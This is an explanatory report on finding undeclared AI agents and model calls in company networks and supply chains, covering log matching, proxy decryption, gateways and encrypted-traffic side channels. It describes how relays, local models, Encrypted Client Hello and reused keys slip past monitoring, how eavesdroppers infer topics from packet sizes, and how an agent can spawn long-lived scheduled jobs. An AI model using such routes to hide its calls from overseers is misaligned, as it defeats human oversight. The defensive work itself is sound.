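# Detecting undeclared AI agents and model calls in networks and software supply chains

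## What counts as an undeclared AI agent or model call

Undeclared AI is AI software that runs in an organisation, or in a product the organisation has bought, but is missing from the record that someone relies on, such as a list of approved programs, a supplier's list of components, or a statement to an inspector. Most of it gets there because employees install chatbots and coding assistants, developers write scripts that send text to a model, or suppliers add models to products that their customers approved years ago. Attackers occasionally plant it. The trade press calls much of this shadow AI, after shadow IT, the older term for programs and services that staff adopt without the IT department's approval.

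An organisation that does not know of a program cannot check where the program sends customer data, or work out afterwards who or what deleted a file. European data protection law also requires an organisation to know which outside firms process personal data on its behalf. Most research on the security of AI agents assumes that the organisation knows which agents it has. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, instead ask which agents are present. They built and tested an open-source detector for Windows laptops, which required definitions that a program could check.

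### Model calls, agents and components

A model call is one request from a program to an AI model, together with the model's reply. The model may run on a provider's servers or on the user's own machine. A person typing into a chatbot causes model calls, and so does an unattended script that sends the day's invoices to a model every night.

An AI agent makes model calls and then acts on the replies. Canale and Soulis count software as an agent when it meets all three of these conditions. It reaches a language model through a remote or local interface. It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell (the program that executes typed commands), the file system, a browser, network services or MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the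 AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Software can meet this definition however it is packaged or sold, so a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines can both count as agents.

Software that meets only some of the conditions is an AI component. Canale and Soulis tested three such components: a process that had loaded the library for running a model, an MCP server on its own, and a client that called a model but had no tools. A component cannot act on the machine by itself, but it can matter as much as an agent for data protection, since a client without tools can still send a customer list abroad.

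The definition covers more than a detector can test directly. Canale and Soulis identify probable agents by looking for a process that communicates with a model and has a shell among its descendants. An agent that edits files or sends web requests from within its own process meets all three conditions, but this rule misses it. The loop is probably the hardest condition to confirm from outside, because a single model call followed by a single command looks the same as the first turn of a loop.

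### Undeclared, unapproved, malicious, hidden

Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, describes shadow IT as "unauthorized, unregulated, and untracked". These words are often used together, but they mean different things, and evidence that one applies is not evidence that the others do.

Software is undeclared if it is missing from the relevant record, such as a firm's inventory, and unapproved if nobody has decided to allow it. A firm may approve a coding assistant for one team but never enter it in the inventory, which makes the assistant approved but undeclared. Security staff may also learn from an expense claim that the marketing department pays for an image generator, and add it to the inventory before anyone has ruled on it, which makes the tool declared but unapproved. Software is malicious if whoever installed it meant to do harm, and deliberately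 hidden if they tried to keep others from finding it.

Canale and Soulis identify four actors behind undeclared agents. The well-intentioned employee installs a tool to get work done, often without knowing that a policy exists. The builder writes a private agent that has no product name and no installer. The third actor is the agent itself, which can install packages, write scripts and schedule tasks with its user's rights. Only the fourth, the evader, hides an agent on purpose. Canale and Soulis expect the well-intentioned employee to account for most cases, and they exclude the evader from their design because "an endpoint detector cannot win against a determined local administrator".

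Not mentioning AI use is also different from hiding it technically. Technology Decisions' *Majority of office workers use AI at work despite policies* (2026) describes a survey for the software company PagerDuty in which 36% of Australian office workers who had used AI at work said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from superiors. Most of them would presumably do so by not telling their manager, which would leave every trace on the network and the laptop in place.

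A technical observation can show that a program contacted a model. Investigators can tell whether the program was undeclared only by checking the record, and whether anyone had approved it only by checking the policy, though neither check reveals a motive.

### The path of a single call

Suppose an analyst writes a forty-line Python script to tidy a folder on a company laptop. The script sends a list of the files to a remote model, receives a suggested command, executes it and reports the result back. When the analyst runs the script, Windows starts the Python interpreter. If the company keeps a process log, it records an entry for python.exe, the same entry that thousands of scripts unrelated to AI produce.

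The script contains the provider's host name, but connecting requires a numeric address, so the laptop first looks one up on a DNS server. Whoever runs that server can see the name and which machine looked it up. Windows also caches the answer on the laptop, for one to five minutes in Canale and Soulis's tests, and other software can read it there. The cache does not show which process made the query, but Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record the query together with the process if an administrator has turned that on.

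Next the laptop opens an encrypted connection to the address. Windows keeps a table of open connections that lists each remote address and the process that owns the connection, but no host names. An observer at the network edge cannot see the process, but can see the address and usually the server's name, which the laptop sends unencrypted in its opening message. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer standard, hides the name. The address alone may prove little, because many providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers carry traffic for many unrelated sites.

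The script sends its prompt and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, over the encrypted connection. An observer on the network path can measure how much data was sent and when, but cannot read it unless the company runs a proxy that decrypts traffic. The provider sees the key, the prompt and the address they came from. The key is also a trace on the laptop, where it stays in a file or system setting between calls.

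The model produces its reply piece by piece, and the provider typically streams the pieces as a series of small packets. Anyone on the network path can record the packets' sizes and timings but can't read their contents. The provider bills the call to the account.

Then the script extracts the command from the reply and starts a shell to run it. A process log now shows a shell as the child of python.exe. An observer at the network edge can't see this step unless the command connects to an outside host. The provider learns the outcome only when the script sends it in the next call, which starts the loop again.

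No single observer sees every part of a model call. The provider sees the account and the text, but not the process that made the call. The laptop's logs record the process and its commands, but not the text. The network operator sees a domain name, an address and the timing of the traffic. Some of these traces also disappear sooner than others. A few minutes after the script ends, the connection has closed and the cached domain name has expired, leaving only the provider's log and bill, the script file, the API key, and whatever the company chose to record at the time.

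How much evidence a model call leaves depends heavily on how the software making it is packaged. Canale and Soulis compared two agents on one workstation across six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration, and history of use. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, left evidence of all six kinds. A short Python script built to reproduce the same behaviour left only a network connection and a shell. The script contacted the provider's real address with an invalid key, so no model answered it, but a working version probably would not have left a product name or an installation record either.

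### Routes to a model

The analyst's script called the provider's API directly, as programs can with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral. An observer can identify the model's maker from the host name in a direct call, but learns less when the call takes another route.

Cloud companies resell models to their existing customers, as Microsoft does through Azure OpenAI and Amazon does through Bedrock. The call may go to the customer's own subdomain, and the customer may make thousands of other connections to the same cloud every hour. Aggregators such as OpenRouter resell many providers' models through one interface, so the connection shows which aggregator was used but not which model. Inference platforms such as Groq and Together AI host open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

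A gateway forwards a program's calls to the model provider, often to log them or limit spending. Cloudflare and Portkey sell hosted gateways, and an organisation can run its own with software such as LiteLLM. Its own gateway can help an organisation see its model calls, since every call that passes through can be recorded in one log. A relay also forwards calls, but it uses a different domain name from the provider's, so an observer who doesn't recognise that domain has no reason to connect it with AI.

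A local model needs no outside connection. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run an open-weight model on the user's machine and answer calls through a local port. These calls produce no DNS lookup, provider log or bill. The evidence is on the machine: a running process, a listening port, a large model file and perhaps a record of the download.

In the remaining route, a customer's program contacts a supplier's server as it always has, and the supplier's computers then make the model call where the customer can't see it.

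Canale and Soulis maintain a catalog of 184 names and address ranges that belong to AI services. Only 50 of the entries are for model providers; the others include aggregators, inference platforms, web assistants, developer tools, gateways and relays. Most agents also let users reroute model calls by editing one setting. An absence of traffic to the well-known providers is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using their models. However, anyone who can read the laptop's configuration can find evidence of the rerouting in that setting.

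### Four hard cases

A developer may add an unapproved AI extension to an approved code editor. The editor has a valid signature and is in the inventory, and the extension runs inside one of the editor's processes, so a log of running programs shows only the editor. The extension needs its own inventory entry. If it can run commands or change files in response to a model's output, it is an undeclared agent inside a declared program. If it only proposes text for the developer to accept, it is arguably a component, meaning a client that calls a model and has no tools of its own. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a security product that now searches laptops for agents, counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. This way of counting fits the case better than a list of installed software does.

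The analyst's forty-line script meets all three conditions for an agent. Without the few lines that execute the model's suggestion, the script would only print it and would count as a component. An observer at the network edge could not confidently tell the two versions apart, although they differ greatly in what they can damage. The script is also hard to record, because software inventories list products and it has no product name. If it calls a provider that the company has approved for another application, its network traffic looks like permitted use.

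The definitions are harder to apply when the supplier of an approved product starts to process customers' documents with a model on its own servers. Nothing changes on the customer's machines, and by the definition above the supplier's software makes the model call, not the customer's. The call is still undeclared if the supplier's component list or contract does not mention it. The customer cannot tell whether this is happening by watching its own network, and has to rely on what the supplier discloses. Whole agents can also run remotely, as GitHub's cloud coding agent does when it edits files and runs tests. Canale and Soulis put such agents out of scope because they leave no footprint on the laptop.

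Finally, an approved agent may start another. If the new program has its own loop, model access and tools, it is a second agent by the definition, and whether it is undeclared depends on how the organisation worded its approval. "Staff may use this coding agent" does not obviously cover a scheduled job that the agent writes and that is still calling a model months later. While the parent agent is running, process ancestry can help link the new program to it. Canale and Soulis saw this by accident when their detector attributed a test MCP server to the AI coding agent running their experiments, which was in fact the server's ancestor. They judged the attribution correct for the machine but wrong for the experiment, and changed the set-up. An organisation that finds a leftover script long after it was written usually has no record of that ancestry.

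### What surveys say about scale

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest survey of employees. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only the 67% who were in work, about 32,000 people, answered the questions about AI at work. Of these, 58% said they used AI intentionally at least every few months. Among employees who used it, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. Some used both.

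Gillespie and colleagues found that almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to doing so against their organisation's policies, and 56% had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to. The second figure shows that it is hard to divide use into approved and unapproved, because many users did not know a tool's status. Inappropriate use was most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may not work. However, some of the gap may exist because a ban makes every use a breach, and organisations may also ban AI after discovering a problem.

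Newer surveys give different figures because their questions differ. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports that 76% of 1,020 employees in a May 2026 poll for the career site Resume Now used personally sourced AI tools for work. In research for the identity company Okta, 52% of workers used tools their employer had not approved. In the PagerDuty survey, 70% of the Australians who had used AI at work had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. Employers may have fully approved some personally sourced tools, and workers may be mistaken about company policy. None of the three polls measured whether a tool was missing from a record, and all three come from companies with an interest in the subject.

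The evidence on breaches comes from a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute conducts for IBM. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to cover shadow AI, so only two years of data are available. The 2026 edition covers a sample of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year, and the average cost of such a breach rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. Sources differ on what these percentages measure. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, while Canale and Soulis describe the earlier 20% as a share of breached organisations.

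Even the doubling should be interpreted with care, because Ponemon draws a different, non-random sample each year, relies on self-reported answers and excludes organisations that avoided a breach. An organisation can attribute a breach to shadow AI only if someone found the AI, and just 29% of the sample ran regular audits for unsanctioned AI. Better detection could produce such a rise without any increase in use, but this explanation is less likely because the share that ran audits had fallen from 34%.

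Surveys of people can miss undeclared AI, which consists of programs. Gillespie and colleagues asked about intentional use and excluded AI that works behind the scenes, so their figures leave out a model on a supplier's server or an agent that another agent started. Their list of tools includes chatbots, voice assistants and robots but has no separate entry for agents. They add that respondents may have under-reported bad conduct even in an anonymous survey. Direct measurement avoids some of these problems. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server. The same vendor reports that security teams see roughly a third of the AI their organisations actually use, but this is at best a rough guide because the vendor sells discovery tools and based the estimate on its own customers.

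### Precision, recall and false alarms

Anyone searching for undeclared agents will raise some false alarms and miss some agents. In a hypothetical example, a company scans 1,000 laptops, 50 of which run an undeclared agent.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared agent (50 laptops) | 40 | 10 |
| No undeclared agent (950 laptops) | 19 | 931 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 of 59, or 68%. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, 19 of 950, or 2%.

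A detector's precision depends on how common what it detects is. If only 5 of the 1,000 laptops had an undeclared agent, the same recall and the same 2% false-positive rate would give 4 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, and precision would drop to 17%.

All three measures also depend on what the tester counts as a real case. An alarm on an approved agent is correct if the task is to find agents and false if the task is to find undeclared ones. An alarm on a lone MCP server could be counted as correct or false, and Canale and Soulis avoid the choice by computing precision and recall on agents only and reporting components separately. The choice of harmless cases matters just as much. Ordinary office laptops will produce few false alarms, but a test may produce many if it includes behavioural twins, which are programs that behave exactly as an agent does but talk to a service that is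 not an AI model.

The unit of counting can greatly change a result. A detector that catches an agent in one scan out of three has a recall of 33% per scan. With eight hourly scans in a working day, it has about a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of catching the agent at least once, assuming that the agent runs all day and that a miss in one scan does not make a miss in the next more likely.

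## Recognising a model service by its name and address

An organisation can start looking for model calls in the DNS, firewall and web proxy logs it probably already keeps. These logs record where machines connect, and network discovery means comparing those destinations with a catalog of AI services.

### From a traffic log to a named service

A DNS log shows that a machine looked up a name, but not whether it then connected or how much data it sent. A machine that reuses a cached answer adds no new entry. A firewall logs the connection itself, though sometimes with only numeric addresses. A sensor at the network edge can record the server's name from the connection's unencrypted opening message. A proxy, which forwards web traffic on users' behalf, can usually record the name, the amount of data and the user.

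Products called cloud access security brokers automate the comparison. A customer of Microsoft's version, Defender for Cloud Apps, uploads its logs or sets up a collector to forward them. The service extracts the traffic data with a parser for the customer's make of firewall and matches it against the catalog. Microsoft updates the results four times a day. Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores* puts the catalog at over 31,000 apps, with separate categories for generative AI, model providers and MCP servers. Virtualization Review (2026) put it at over 37,000 in July. Each app gets a risk score based on more than 90 factors, such as its maker's security certifications and data-retention policy. The score does not reflect what an employee sent to the app.

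The quality of a match depends on what the log records. According to Microsoft's *Create snapshot Cloud Discovery reports*, web addresses identify apps more accurately than numeric addresses. Of the 35 log formats Microsoft lists, eight contain no web address for the destination, eight contain no username, and four contain neither.

Makers of network sensors use the same method with shorter lists. Corelight advertises more than 100 domain-pattern rules that identify over 80 additional AI services, and combines a provider's several domains into a single entry. These figures do not measure how many real model calls the rules catch.

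### What one log line supports

Here is an invented log line from a company proxy that does not decrypt traffic. The host belongs to a fictional provider listed in the catalog.

```
2026-11-17 14:02:31  user=m.okafor  src=10.20.4.87
dst=203.0.113.40:443  host=api.model-provider.example
sent=48211  received=6904  action=allowed
```

An investigator can conclude that a machine at the internal address 10.20.4.87, with m.okafor signed in, opened an encrypted connection to the provider, sent about 48 kilobytes and received about 7. If the provider runs its chatbot on a different host, a program probably made the connection, not a person in a browser.

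The line does not prove that a model replied. Setting up an encrypted connection can use several kilobytes by itself, and a request with an invalid key also gets an answer. The line does not show how many model calls took place either, since a program can send many over one connection. A scheduled script may have made the connection while Okafor was at lunch. The investigator also cannot tell from the line whether the program was an agent or whether it was undeclared.

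A firewall that logs only addresses would reduce the line to 10.20.4.87 and 203.0.113.40. That might still be enough to identify the model service if only its provider used the second address, but not if the address belonged to a content-delivery network.

### Decryption at the company proxy

A company can learn more by decrypting the traffic. It installs an extra certificate on its laptops so that they trust the certificates its proxy issues for other sites. When a laptop connects to a model provider, the proxy answers in the provider's place with a newly generated certificate, decrypts the request, applies the company's rules, and encrypts the request again for the real server. Decryption adds the request's full web address, headers and body to what the company can see, according to Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*.

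Decrypting a model call usually reveals the API key in the headers, and the model's name and the prompt in the body. The body also lists any tools that the program offers the model. A request that offers a tool for running shell commands is much better evidence of an agent than a host name is, and a later request that contains a command's output shows that the program ran the command. Decryption can also help to find remote MCP servers. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare first searched its logs for host names containing "mcp", for common paths such as /mcp, and for the protocol's method names inside request bodies. Only the host name search works without decryption, and Cloudflare called the signals "very basic".

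Matching by name does not require decryption. Cloudflare's *Enable TLS decryption (optional)* notes that customers who leave it off can still write rules based on the user, device, IP address and server name. Some discovery products do require decryption, including Cloudflare's shadow AI report, as Kagan and Steinberger explain in *Unmasking the Unseen*. Microsoft's network service can discover local agents only if traffic is decrypted and Microsoft's client software is installed on the laptop.

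Some programs stop working when a proxy decrypts their traffic. Many mobile apps use certificate pinning, so they accept only particular certificates and reject the proxy's. In mutual TLS the client must also present a certificate, which the proxy cannot pass on. The usual remedy is to exempt the program or site, but Cloudflare's customers then cannot log or block its individual requests. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Transport Layer Security inspection*, its service automatically exempts destinations including Dropbox, Signal, WhatsApp and Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. By default, Cloudflare inspects encrypted web traffic only on the standard port, 443, but an administrator can extend inspection to other ports.

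Decryption may be unacceptable even where it works. Whoever controls a proxy that can read prompts can also read everything else that passes through it, including private messages and medical appointments. Microsoft advises companies to tell users before turning inspection on. It also says it keeps the signing keys in its servers' memory, not in dedicated security hardware. Cloudflare decrypts traffic in its own data centres, in memory only, so a company that uses the service to find out who processes its data adds Cloudflare as another processor. On personal devices, Cloudflare suggests limiting inspection to traffic for the company's own addresses, which would leave an employee's direct calls to a model provider uninspected. Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by designing their detector never to read content.

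### Where matching fails

By default, Defender for Cloud Apps cannot discover an app that is missing from its catalog, though a customer can add an entry. It can also miss some of a listed app's traffic. Microsoft warns that vendors add and change addresses, or use different ones for their web, desktop and mobile versions, so a block may work for one version and not another. An earlier version of Canale and Soulis's much smaller catalog had a similar gap, as it lacked the IPv6 addresses that Anthropic documents for its API. An analyst can look through the domains that matched nothing, but in a large company that list is long and mostly unrelated to AI.

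A few providers avoid the problem of shared addresses by publishing address ranges that serve only their API. With Anthropic's range in the catalog, Canale and Soulis's detector could identify the provider from the address alone. Otherwise, it needs a host name from a cached lookup that soon expires. Some host names are ambiguous too. Eight of the catalog's 184 entries are for hosts that also serve non-AI traffic, such as huggingface.co, where people download datasets as well as models. Without other evidence, the detector assigns at most low confidence to a connection to one of these hosts.

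A catalog can list an aggregator as easily as a model provider, but a match does not identify the model. Many developers presumably choose an aggregator because one account gives them access to hundreds of models, so Corelight seems to overstate the case when it describes proxies and aggregators as "among the most sophisticated evasion categories". Relays are harder to catalog because anyone can set up another under a new domain. The catalog that Canale and Soulis maintain includes seven publicly known ones. Decryption helps with both aggregators and relays, because a request to an aggregator includes the model's name, and a request to an unknown relay usually has the same format as one to the provider.

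Models resold through a cloud provider are easier to handle, because a rule can match every customer's subdomain of a service such as Azure OpenAI. A subdomain that the company does not recognise suggests that someone is using an outside account.

Traffic from a laptop on home or hotel wi-fi does not pass through the office firewall. Companies can install software that sends this traffic through the proxy from anywhere, or they can collect logs on the laptop itself. Microsoft logs connections on the device by combining Defender for Cloud Apps with Defender for Endpoint, which records the user and machine for each connection without rerouting any traffic. On Macs it records only TCP connections, so it misses HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's protocol that uses UDP instead. Neither approach covers a phone or home computer that the company does not manage.

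Calls to a local model never reach the network. An observer may catch the model's download, and Canale and Soulis's catalog has two entries for sites that distribute models. But a download does not show that anyone ran the model, and a file copied from a USB stick leaves no network record. Microsoft names Ollama among the unmanaged agents that its network service can discover, but the service must detect it from something other than the model calls. Cloudflare acknowledges the same gap for local MCP servers, which "never generate network traffic". Corelight's claim that the network "sees everything" is therefore false for local models, and for any laptop whose traffic does not pass a Corelight sensor.

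Two programs on one laptop may call the same provider. If a company-approved translation tool and an analyst's own script both use that provider's API, their log lines show the same user, machine and destination host. A better catalog cannot separate them, because its entry is correct in both cases. The problem is smaller on a server that should run only one application, since any call from a different machine stands out. On a developer's laptop, the observer needs other evidence, such as the process that opened the connection or the API key sent over it.

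### Encrypted Client Hello

The server name in the opening message is the easiest evidence for an observer on the network path to collect, but Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides it. The server's operator publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS. The client uses this key to encrypt an opening message containing the real name, then places it inside an outer opening message that contains a harmless name, typically the hosting company's. An observer can read only the outer name.

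The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, on 3 March 2026. It is a Proposed Standard, the first of two levels on the IETF's standards track. The specification states that the method is "not in itself sufficient to protect the identity of the server". Anyone who can read an unencrypted DNS lookup still learns the site's name, and the numeric address remains visible. An observer who sees only the address knows which hosting company the client reached, but not which of the sites behind it. The specification calls those sites an anonymity set. If the hosting company uses a different key for each site, each set has only one member and the observer can identify the site. The client can also reveal the site by contacting another server to check that the site's certificate is still valid.

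Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) does little to hide an AI provider that has its own published addresses, because the address already identifies it. ECH hides much more when the provider shares a content-delivery network with thousands of other sites and the client also encrypts its DNS lookups.

Rescorla and colleagues mention that companies can switch ECH off by policy on machines they manage, or intercept and decrypt the connections. Products from the two leading vendors, Microsoft and Cloudflare, work poorly with ECH. Microsoft's inspection service does not support it because the proxy needs the server's name to generate a matching certificate, and Microsoft's *Known limitations for Global Secure Access* adds that the client software does not support encrypted DNS either. Cloudflare recommends disabling ECH in browsers or blocking web traffic that has no server name. Blocking suits an earlier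 draft of ECH, which left the name out, but under the published standard the outer message normally contains a name, so the filter may let such connections through. Administrators also cannot simply count the connections that use ECH, because clients that have no key may send a dummy version designed to look the same.

### One gateway, and refusal of the rest

A company can give approved model calls a single route and refuse the others, rather than try to recognise every call. It sets up a gateway that holds the accounts with model providers, and gives each approved program its own key to the gateway. The gateway logs every call with the program's key, while the firewall refuses connections to model services from anywhere else. TechTarget's *5 clues your network has shadow AI* treats API traffic that bypasses a central gateway as a sign of undeclared use, and this arrangement makes such traffic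 simple to check for.

A company can set its firewall to block only the AI services that the catalog lists or, more strictly, every destination that nobody has approved, whether or not it is related to AI. Cloudflare's customers can block listed services by marking each app as approved, unapproved or in review, and blocking the unapproved ones. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare can similarly block MCP calls that bypass a company's approved portal.

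| Limit | Refusing listed AI services | Refusing all unapproved destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Service missing from the catalog | Remains | Removed |
| Shared addresses | Remains | Reduced |
| Aggregators and relays | Removed only for listed ones | Removed |
| Laptops off the network | Remains unless client software carries their traffic | Remains unless client software carries their traffic |
| Local models | Remains | Remains |
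| Two programs calling the same provider | Removed if each has its own key | Removed if each has its own key |
| Model calls from a supplier's servers | Remains | Remains |

The stricter version needs no catalog of AI services, because it blocks a new relay along with every other unapproved site. It suits servers, which may need only a dozen outside destinations. It is hard to impose on office laptops, whose users visit new websites all day and would need an exception for each. Exceptions can also admit more than intended. If the firewall works by numeric address, approving one site on a content-delivery network admits the others at that address, and approving a large cloud platform may admit the models that the platform resells.

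Keys identify programs only if each program uses its own. If the analyst copies the translation tool's key into the forty-line script, the gateway attributes the script's calls to the translation tool. The gateway can still log the content of those calls, so a reviewer might notice requests for shell commands under the translation tool's key.

Blocking connections may also move AI use to places where the company has no logs. Canale and Soulis expect this whenever a company blocks AI tools before it knows which ones its staff use, which is one reason their detector only informs users. They do not measure the effect. For example, an employee whose laptop blocks a chatbot can open it on a personal phone and retype the question, and the company's log will show the blocked connection but not the later use.

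## Recognising model traffic by packet sizes and timing

A catalog cannot match a relay that nobody has listed, and Encrypted Client Hello can hide the name of a listed service. Anyone on the network path can still record the size, direction and arrival time of every packet. Since 2024, several research groups have used these measurements to work out which model answered an encrypted request and what the request was about. An organisation looking for undeclared AI first needs to know whether the traffic came from a model at all.

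### Why model traffic has a shape

A language model streams its reply as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *NetEcho* (2025), a study of how eavesdroppers can reconstruct conversations, says that producing a token takes a lot of computation, which makes the gaps between tokens noticeable and fairly stable.

Encryption does little to disguise the tokens' lengths. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship for modern web encryption as

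encrypted size = original size + C

where C is a small constant. A packet with a long token in it is therefore larger than a packet with a short one. A web page usually looks different, because the server can send it as fast as the connection allows, mostly in packets of the maximum size.

Some services group several tokens into one packet, which leaves only their total length visible. A program can also request the complete reply in one piece, so an observer sees a pause followed by a block of data, which could come from any slow web service. Streaming matters in a chat window, where a person is waiting, but not in a script that processes invoices overnight. Unattended model calls may therefore be harder to recognise than those made by a person using a chat window.

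Researchers often describe traffic in bursts. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) defines a burst as a run of consecutive data-carrying packets in one direction. Packets that only acknowledge receipt do not count. A burst ends only when data travels the other way, however long the pauses within it. Its duration is the time from its first packet to its last.

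Here is an invented trace of a program that calls a model twice over one connection.

| Burst | Direction | Packet times (ms) | Packet sizes (bytes) | Total (bytes) | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To server | 0, 2 | 1,380, 440 | 1,820 | 2 |
| 2 | From server | 410, 440, 471, 500, 532 | 152, 149, 155, 151, 148 | 755 | 122 |
| 3 | To server | 1,900, 1,902 | 1,380, 930 | 2,310 | 2 |
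| 4 | From server | 2,350, 2,381 | 153, 150 | 303 | 31 |

Burst 1 is the request. The pause of about 400 milliseconds that follows is consistent with a model processing the prompt before generating output. Burst 2 is five small packets about 30 milliseconds apart, which is consistent with a streamed reply. If each packet has 145 bytes of fixed overhead, the five tokens are 7, 4, 10, 6 and 3 characters long.

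Burst 3 is 490 bytes larger than burst 1. An agent could produce that difference by running a command and sending the whole conversation back with the output added. A chat program could also produce it if the user clicked on a suggested follow-up question, and nothing in the trace shows that a command ran.

### Client fingerprints

A program that opens an encrypted connection first sends a message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. JA3 and its successor JA4 condense that list into a short code. An observer can compute the code without decrypting anything and look it up in a table of known software.

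As Canale and Soulis note, these codes characterise the client library that opened the connection. Most programmers use the encryption software that comes with Python, Node.js or a browser engine, so their programs inherit its fingerprint. The analyst's forty-line script has the same fingerprint whether it calls a model or a weather service, and shares it with many other Python scripts. A coding assistant built on a browser engine may look like a browser. A library update can also change the fingerprint even if the program's purpose stays the same.

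A fingerprint is more useful when combined with the server name. If a connection to a chatbot's website has a Python fingerprint, it probably came from a program rather than a person using a browser. But a fingerprint cannot distinguish an agent from another program that behaves the same way, because both can use the same library.

### Recovering text and topics

The first widely known attack on streamed replies used token lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) examined 16 AI services and found that 11 exposed these lengths and three more may have. They trained two language models to turn sequences of lengths back into English, one for the opening of a reply and one for the sentences that followed. They tested the models on 10,000 replies from GPT-4.

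Weiss and colleagues report that they accurately reconstructed the first segment of a reply, roughly its opening sentence, in 29% of cases and inferred its topic in 55%. Over whole replies, they inferred the topic in 38% of cases and came close to the actual wording in 5.5%. Opening sentences are easier because assistants tend to start in stock ways, often by repeating the question, which also reveals what the user asked.

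McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to identify the topic of a conversation rather than its wording. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they also sent each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. They tested the classifiers on versions of the question that were not used in training.

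Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. A score of 100% means the classifier can find every target conversation without a false alarm, while guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and its lowest score was 71.2%, on Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually mattered more than timing. On Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100.0% and timing alone gave at most 64.3%.

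Real eavesdroppers would rarely encounter the topic they were looking for. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% if the eavesdropper needed to find only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. If the eavesdropper needed to find half of them, precision stayed at 100% for eight of those models and fell to between 0.2% and 10.5% for the other nine.

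Such a sharp drop is a sign of a small test. The projected values fit a test with about 2,300 unrelated conversations, in which 100% means no false alarms and 10.5% means one. The test would probably have missed a true rate of one false alarm in 5,000. In the projected traffic, that rate would produce two false alarms for every target conversation, and the eavesdropper would find at most a fifth of the targets. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively, but add that an attacker with more training data could do better than they did.

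### Recognising agents, models and tasks

The other two studies are more useful for identifying what software is running. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built AgentPrint, described in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, to recognise custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users equip with their own instructions, files and tools. A tool often leaves a visible pattern in the traffic. An image generator, for example, first produces a short description, then pauses, then sends a large amount of data.

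Zhang and colleagues collected 7,311 traffic traces from 50 popular GPTs. They divided each trace into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each direction in every slice, and trained a neural network to identify the GPT from these counts. The F1 score, defined as 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, averaged 0.866 over the 50 GPTs when the observer could see all the browser's traffic during a conversation, including visits to linked sites. It averaged 0.824 when the observer could see only the traffic between the user and ChatGPT. The network most often confused GPTs that mainly produced plain text.

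The study's conditions made recognition easier. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each GPT's special functions and discarded text-only replies of fewer than 500 characters. They also assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time. The GPTs' built-in tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so the traces record only traffic between a browser and a website. A coding agent that runs commands on a laptop would probably produce a different pattern, with a new model call after each command. AgentPrint included no examples of such traffic.

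Pouryousef and colleagues tried to recognise the model itself. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open-weight models, repeating each prompt 100 times, which gave 60,000 interactions in total. The prompts came from six categories, such as summarising and writing code. They also recorded teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing and contract analysis. The paper's abstract and detailed results give different accuracies.

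| What the classifier had to identify | Abstract | Detailed results | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six prompt categories | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten multi-agent tasks | up to 90.7% | up to 86.0% | 10% |

The number of multi-agent runs also differs. The abstract gives 2,838, while the methods section describes 4,070 successful runs, of which Pouryousef and colleagues kept 3,970. They do not explain the differences. The abstract may describe an earlier round of data collection, but the figures in the detailed results are safer to use because the paper shows how they were obtained.

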